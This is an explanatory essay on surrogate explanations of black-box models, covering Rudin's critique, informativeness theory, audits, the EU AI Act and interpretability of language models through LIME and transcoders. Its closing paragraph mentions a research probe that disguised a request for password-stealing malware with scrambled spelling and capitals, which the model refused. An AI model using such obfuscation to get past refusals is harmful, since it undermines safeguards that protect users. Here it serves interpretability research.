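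Rudin also argues that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which is too often to trust either the explanation or the black box. For a particular applicant, we can run both models and see whether they agree. But this check catches only wrong outputs, and the fee tree gives the wrong reason even when its output matches the black box's.

Rudin's practical arguments are stronger. Someone who uses an explanation to fix a faulty black box has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The black box may also be no more accurate than a simple model. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. A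 long questionnaire also makes data errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would still force them to try one.

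Rudin accepts that simple models can take more computation and expertise to build. They are also easier to misread than they look. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites evidence that the explanations people read off decision trees and rule lists can contain any number of unnecessary conditions.

The path through a decision tree can include conditions that made no difference to the prediction, and these have to be removed before the path is a good account of the decision. Suppose a tree predicts default for any borrower with a credit score below 600, and for other borrowers only if they are behind on payments. A borrower with a score of 720 who is behind follows the path "score of at least 600, and behind". But the tree predicts default for everyone who is behind, so the score made no difference.

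The main limit of Rudin's advice is that only the people who build or buy a model can follow it. An applicant, a journalist or an auditor has to deal with a model somebody else chose. Rudin thinks COMPAS, for example, would be readable if its owner published it. A surrogate may be all that outsiders can get until the law requires more.

### Are surrogates like scientific models?

Defenders of surrogates reply that an explanation can be useful without being completely true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin that the natural sciences are full of idealisations, or deliberate distortions. Physicists get good predictions from a model of gases in which molecules have no size. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* compares simple global surrogates with the toy models that scientists use to understand complex phenomena, though it notes that a surrogate describes another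 model rather than something in the world.

We can query a black box as often as we like and easily measure the surrogate's error, which is rarely possible with a gas or an economy. But the reader of a surrogate usually doesn't know what it leaves out, whereas a physicist who models gas molecules as points knows that they have a size and can work out when it matters.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an inaccurate explanation can still provide understanding if its users know where and how it departs from the model. Fidelity figures for each leaf of a surrogate tree help users learn this, as does a list of inputs on which the surrogate failed.

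The same paper argues that if we accept a readable model that fits the world imperfectly, we should also accept a readable surrogate that fits the black box imperfectly. This is persuasive if the question is about the world, such as which borrowers tend to default. But if an applicant asks why the bank refused a loan, a readable model that the bank used to decide gives the exact reason, even if its prediction was wrong, while a surrogate for a black box can only approximate the reason.

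*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends post hoc explanations by their effects. It notes that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that we rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the system. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

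Those maps are not surrogates, and Hatherley and colleagues also discuss studies with less favorable results. In some, people did worse with explanations than without them. In another, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. The radiology result shows that an explanation can help without reproducing the system's reasoning, but each kind of explanation needs to be tested separately.

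Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a doctor who can predict how a system's output would respond to different inputs has some causal understanding of the system, even without knowing its inner workings. They call this functional understanding. A surrogate can provide it, but only if the region it covers includes the changed inputs, such as those of borrowers whose fee the bank has waived.

### What an explanation rules out

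In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask how much we learn about the black box from one explanation. They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions the black box could be, given what we already know. For example, if we know only that the black box is a tree with at most three levels, $\mathcal{F}$ contains all such trees.

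When we see the output at the query $x_0$, we can discard every function that gives a different output there. Call the remaining set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. When we see the explanation, we can also discard every function that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. An explanation is *informative* if it makes the set less complex:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}).$$

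Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. To calculate it, we draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the data distribution and give each a random label $\sigma_i$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then we look for the function in the set that fits these labels best, and average over all draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

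For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because random labels agree with that function as often as they disagree.

An explanation that only repeats the black box's output is perfectly accurate but rules out no functions. Others rule out some functions but still aren't informative, because the remaining functions could do almost anything.

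### Why a gradient says so little

The gradient at the query gives the weights of the tangent, the simplest local linear surrogate. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that gradients, LIME and six other methods all approximate the black box locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the error measure. Under this account, a gradient is a surrogate with an extremely small neighbourhood.

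If we know the black box is linear, its gradient and its output at one point determine it, so the complexity falls to zero. But Günther and colleagues prove that if the black box could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at any input away from the edge of the input space.

The proof uses the fact that a differentiable function can change its slope over a tiny distance. With probability 1, none of the $n$ random inputs coincides with the query. If a function has the right output at the query and fits the random labels well, we can therefore give it the required gradient by altering it only in a ball around the query that is too small to contain any of the random inputs. This doesn't change how well it fits the labels, so the set fits random labels equally well with and without the explanation.

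With a single feature, we could make this change by adding

$$h(x) = s\,(x - x_0)\left(1 - \frac{(x-x_0)^2}{w^2}\right)^2$$

within a distance $w$ of the query and nothing elsewhere. This leaves the output at the query unchanged and raises the slope there by $s$. With $s = 10$ and $w = 0.001$, no output changes by more than 0.003, and only inputs within 0.001 of the query change at all. An applicant who learns the slope at one point therefore learns nothing certain about a slightly higher income or credit score.

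This can happen even if the black box is simple on a large scale. Günther and colleagues consider functions that always stay close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient is again uninformative, because it may reflect only a wiggle. A line fitted across a wider ball would be little affected by the wiggles and would describe such a function well.

An explanation can draw on much of the input space and still be uninformative. SHAP values, for example, depend on average outputs over large parts of the space, but they are uninformative if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any finite set of labels in tiny leaves and still produce the averages that the SHAP values require.

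### What makes an explanation informative

One remedy is to know more about the black box in advance. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if we have limits on both the slope and how fast the slope changes:

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \alpha, \qquad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(z)\| \le \beta\,\|x - z\|.$$

A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the slope could still change from one extreme to the other over a tiny distance. If the slope is at most $\alpha$ and changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the tangent is accurate to within $\beta t^2/2$ at distance $t$ from the query. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the output at the query is enough to predict the black box to within 0.1 at a distance of 0.1, and adding the gradient reduces that margin to 0.01. At a distance of 1, the margin is 1 with or without the gradient.

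Prior knowledge can make an explanation much more informative. Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and that the auditor knows the model is linear. The auditor asks for the nearest input that gets a different label. The line from the query to that input is perpendicular to the model's boundary, so the differences between the two inputs are proportional to the model's weights. If the inputs don't differ in some feature, the model ignores that feature, so a single query is enough to check whether the model uses it. Learning a linear model from labels alone takes more queries as the number of features grows.

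We rarely have such knowledge about a bank's neural network. The alternative is to add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a number $\beta$ such that, for any two inputs within $r$ of the query, the explanations differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the inputs. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative for any differentiable black box with a limited slope.

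For gradients, the guarantee limits how fast the slope can change inside the ball. The tangent's error there is therefore at most $\beta r^2/2$, so the guarantee amounts to publishing a surrogate with its radius and worst-case error. One counterexample would refute the claim that the output is within 0.005 of $x - 0.245$ for every $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas if the black box could be any differentiable function, no finite number of queries could refute the claim that its slope at 0.5 is 1.

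A provider should therefore publish every local surrogate with its radius and error. LIME's list of weights comes with neither, so a reader cannot tell which other applicants the weights describe or how accurately.

In practice, the error will usually be an average measured on a sample, such as 98% agreement inside the ball. That may not be informative by the standard of Günther and colleagues, who study anchors. An anchor is a rule that marks out a box around the query where most inputs get the same label, so it is in effect a constant surrogate with its region and fidelity attached. They prove that if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor is informative when it holds for 100% of the box and uninformative otherwise. This is because, below 100%, the tree could fit any finite set of random labels using exceptions too small to affect the percentage.

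But the 98% anchor is clearly useful. Anyone who uses it to predict the label of a random input from the box will be right 98% of the time, while a gradient supports no such prediction. The definition treats the anchor and the gradient alike because it depends on the function that fits random labels best. It also counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how much information an explanation provides and leave that to future work.

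### How outsiders can check local explanations

The provider still supplies the published radius and error, and a provider who controls both the model and the explanation method can produce misleading surrogates. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the provider and the recipient don't trust each other.

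*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data an outsider needs to check local explanations. The auditor gets a random sample of cases, such as job applicants, with the model's decision and the local explanation for each, and cannot choose which cases to query. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that they disagree with the model on more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the cases in their own region.

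To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall into its region. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random case does so, for the smallest region any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an audit that needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\eta^2}$$

cases, apart from constants and logarithms, where $\eta$ is the margin of error that the auditor accepts. They also prove a lower limit. For nearly any distribution of cases and any method of auditing, there are models and explanations for which the number of cases must grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With fewer, the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. If the regions become a hundred times smaller, the auditor needs nearly a hundred times as many cases.

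In the earlier five-feature example, a cube of radius 0.1 contains one in 3,125 inputs if they are evenly spread. An auditor who can't choose the inputs has to collect about 930,000 to find 299 inside that cube, and about 30 million if the radius is 0.05. An auditor who can choose them can draw all 299 directly from the cube, whatever its size.

When a model has many features, a linear explanation may be accurate only in an extremely small region. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lies on three nested spheres of nearly the same size. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in that ball or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is about one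 data point in 20,000 with ten features and less than one in a billion with twenty.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model's explanations are trustworthy. They recommend an independent auditor with more access to the model. Their theorems concern the hardest cases, and they accept that large regions make an audit feasible. A provider who wants outsiders to check its explanations therefore has a reason to prefer surrogates that cover more people. But passing the audit shows only that the surrogate's outputs match the model's, so the fee tree could pass too.

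### The EU's right to explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. It covers decisions that a bank, employer or other organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that score people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

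The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. Anyone who wants to use the right will therefore need to check whether it already applies to the system involved.

The article prescribes no method of explanation and no minimum fidelity. Rudin raised the same problem with the EU's earlier data protection law, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods would be appropriate under the AI Act without additional information.

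A surrogate could probably supply part of what Article 86 requires. If a bank tells an applicant that arrears were a main element of the decision, it is making a claim about features, so it should first have checked that the output changes when only the arrears change. The surrogate's region should include the applicant and the changes the applicant could realistically make. A surrogate cannot show what role the system played, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it, so the bank has to explain that separately. If the bank had made the decision with a small decision tree, it could give the applicant the path through the tree, leaving out the conditions that made no difference.

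## Can surrogates explain large language models?

Surrogates can explain narrow parts of a large language model's behaviour, such as which sentences in a prompt led it to answer "yes". A short explanation can't capture everything such a model does. Suzuki and Wang conclude from their inequality that explanations should cover only the behaviour that matters for an application.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Before fitting a surrogate, we have to decide which prompts count as close to each other and which output the surrogate should approximate.

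### Distance, output and region for text

LIME varies a prompt by deleting words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that it removes every copy of a chosen word at once and that a variation's weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing. If $s$ of $d$ distinct words are missing, the weight is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

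with a default bandwidth of $\nu = 0.25$. In a prompt with 20 distinct words, removing any one of them gives a weight of 0.995, so a version without "not" counts as just as close as a version without "the". A version with half the words missing still has a weight of 0.5.

LIME's region also contains only shortened copies of the prompt, so it leaves out paraphrases. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts, can bring paraphrases in because texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But the region then depends on that network, which is a second black box.

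The output is easiest to imitate when the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no". Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the log-odds,

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the log-odds are 1.1. Suppose deleting a sentence makes the model more likely to start with "Well", and the two probabilities fall to 30% and 10%. The probability of "yes" has halved, but the log-odds are still 1.1 because "yes" is still three times as likely as "no". Calculating log-odds requires token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 models for this reason.

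For longer answers, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, measure how similar each new answer's embedding is to that of the original answer. The surrogate then predicts this score. It can show which words keep the answer roughly the same, but it may miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as an added "not".

A global surrogate for a language model has to cover a narrower range of inputs than all possible prompts. The natural choice is the prompts for one task, such as the customer emails a bank sorts with the model. *Learning to Explain* (2025) takes this approach with ProtoSurE, a surrogate trained to imitate a language model's classifications across a dataset. ProtoSurE explains these classifications by comparing sentences with typical examples.

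### What theory shows about word deletion and attention

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights for a text settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows. For a linear classifier, LIME's weight for each word is roughly the classifier's weight for that word times the word's value in the input. For simple decision trees that check whether certain words are present, LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the prediction. LIME's weights for a sum of models are approximately the sum of its weights for each model, so its weights for a random forest are approximately the average of its weights for the individual trees.

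These results concern classifiers that work from word counts, which are much simpler than language models. The number of samples the theorem requires also grows like $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, the exponential factor alone is about $10^{69}$, while LIME draws 5,000 samples. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The choice of bandwidth matters here too. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

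Language models also calculate attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These weights are available without fitting a surrogate, but they are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against an answer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for LIME's weights and for gradients in a classifier with one attention layer, and compared them with its attention weights. In one review, the attention weights ranked "popular" highest. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive rating.

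### Fidelity and cost on language models

The main practical obstacle is the number of queries. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 variations per explanation. At that rate, explaining 50 outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries and costs over \$100. At the price Liu and colleagues list, \$2.50 per million input tokens, explaining a single answer about a 100,000-token document would cost about \$125, even if the variations average half its length. *Focus-LIME* (2026) handles long documents by using a proxy model to choose the neighbourhood.

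Liu and colleagues run LIME on a cheap model and use the resulting explanation for an expensive one. They first test on a sample whether the cheap model's explanations reach 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the expensive model. Then, for each input, they check that both models give the same answer, and run LIME on the expensive model if they don't. For GPT-4o, this cut the cost of LIME by an average of 89% on film-review sentences and 71% on exam questions.

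The 90% is a relative tolerance, so it has the weakness described earlier. Suppose that 85% of a prompt's variations keep the original answer and that LIME's surrogate for the expensive model is right on 92% of them. The cheap model's surrogate then needs to be right on only 83%, so one that always predicts the original answer would pass. The explanations in the study still contained useful information. Adding misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts lowered its accuracy on film reviews to below 80%. Removing the examples that the cheap model's explanations marked as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% using random deletion.

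Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one language model's explanations carry over to another. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence or word at a time, and recorded the change in log-odds. They report $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to another model's values.

| Quantity compared | Median $r^2$ between models |
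|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |

Two models can therefore agree on an answer for different reasons. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on sentences rose to 0.51–0.56, which supports Liu and colleagues' rule that the two models must agree first. Transfer also works better when a single sentence strongly supports the answer. On the one-third of prompts where this was clearest, Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest.

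Attention again poorly predicted the effect of deleting a sentence. The models' average attention weights were very similar to one another ($r^2$ of 0.904), but they accounted for almost none of the variation in that effect ($r^2$ of 0.002).

### Replacing parts of the network

Researchers who can see inside a model can replace parts of it with more readable ones. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token separately. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) proposed transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. People can often match these units, called features, to concepts such as "in an acronym".

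Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this idea at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In their version, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $y^\ell$ is the real output of layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ the imitation, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features}).$$

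Like LIME's objective, this adds error and complexity together, but the error concerns the network's intermediate results instead of its final output.

Researchers then ran an 18-layer model with all its MLP layers replaced and its attention layers left in place. With the largest replacement, which had 10 million features, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives 50% as the figure for complete replacement.

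Agreement can be much higher on a narrower region of inputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small model on prompts about an AI agent's memory. The models and the selection of prompts also differ, so the narrower region may explain only part of the gap.

### An exact match on one prompt

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues build a version of the replacement for one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention weights and the scaling factors at their values from that run. Then, at each layer and token, they add the error term

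$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell.$$

The corrected replacement has exactly the same intermediate results and output as the original on that prompt.

We can make any surrogate exact at one input by adding an error term. For example, we can use the constant $1/2$ as a surrogate for the black box $x^2$. At $x = 0.8$, the black box returns 0.64, so adding an error term of 0.14 makes the constant exact there. At $x = 0.6$, the corrected constant still returns 0.64, but the black box returns 0.36. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the features explain the output, because the error terms could account for most of it.

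The two versions fit the definition of a surrogate explanation as follows.

| | All MLP layers replaced | Version for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Prompts similar to the training text | A single prompt |
| Error | Different next token on 50% of the selected prompts | Zero |
| Complexity | Millions of features | Tens to hundreds of nodes after pruning |
| Unexplained parts | Attention | Attention and error terms |

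The method fits the definition of a surrogate only loosely. The definition requires a match on a ball around the input, but the version for one prompt guarantees a match only at the input itself. Both versions keep the original attention layers or their results, so neither is a simple model that runs on its own. Neither treats the model as a black box, because training the features requires the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Outsiders can use the method on open models, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe replications and extensions in a joint report on Neuronpedia. To explain a closed model, outsiders would have to study an open one and assume that the two work alike, but Chlenski and colleagues' results give little support for that assumption.

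### How much the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues show the computation on one prompt as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly each node affects others. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters.

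The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. They measure the loss by the *completeness score*, the share of the nodes' input that comes from other explained nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Removed nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, complexity and error traded off as follows.

| Nodes kept | 236 | 137 | 55 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
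| Completeness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The *replacement score* is a stricter measure: the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the training of the features and tested them on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. Before any pruning, average completeness over 100 prompts was 0.90, but the replacement score was only 0.62, so even with the improved features, 38% of the influence passed through error terms, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is lower because errors add up along a path. If each node gets 90% of its input from explained nodes, a path with five steps avoids all error terms only 59% of the time.

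The error terms can also be important to the model's computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier graphs of this kind, built from a different type of feature, in which removing some of the error terms severely disrupted the model.

Fixing the attention weights also hides part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way to break down attention too.

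### Does the replacement work like the original?

Replacement models match the network's intermediate results, so they offer better evidence about its mechanism than a surrogate that matches only the outputs. But different features can produce the same intermediate results, so the mechanism still needs testing. If a graph shows that one feature drives another, suppressing the first in the original model should weaken the second. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in their graphs and the effects they measured. When they changed features in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

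The penalty on active features can favour the wrong mechanism. Suppose one concept in a network triggers a second, which triggers a third. A feature that contributes to several layers can produce all the later effects directly, so the replacement model needs fewer active features but loses the intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates such shortcuts in a toy model with a known mechanism and reports preliminary signs of them in real language models.

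Retraining can also produce different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B twice, changing only the random starting values. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. About half of these matched features closely resembled single neurons of the original model, and in smaller transcoders most of them did. Researchers may therefore explain the same layer differently depending on the training run, much as refitted trees gave different explanations of random forests.

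Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that such neurons did much worse than features. But after Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small trained correction, the neurons matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reproduced the layer's own output less well. Some of what transcoders learn therefore helps them imitate a layer but doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. The transcoders tested each cover a single layer, and the evidence on Anthropic's kind is still preliminary.

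### Unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with small transformers trained to close nested brackets of 20 types. They compressed the vectors that determine attention in the last layer to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often made different predictions.

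Another simplification put all the attention on a single token. The simplified model matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so anyone studying the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy. The researchers also trained larger models on Java code, and the simplified versions of these models were less faithful on other programming languages than on Java.

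A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), shows one way this can happen. A network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions of its internal representation with the most variation, the easy feature was preserved perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. If the familiar inputs require only the easy feature, testing on them would not reveal the loss.

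Replacement models have a similar problem with unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Anyone using a replacement model to study disguised requests should therefore measure its completeness on such requests, because scores from ordinary text may be much too high.
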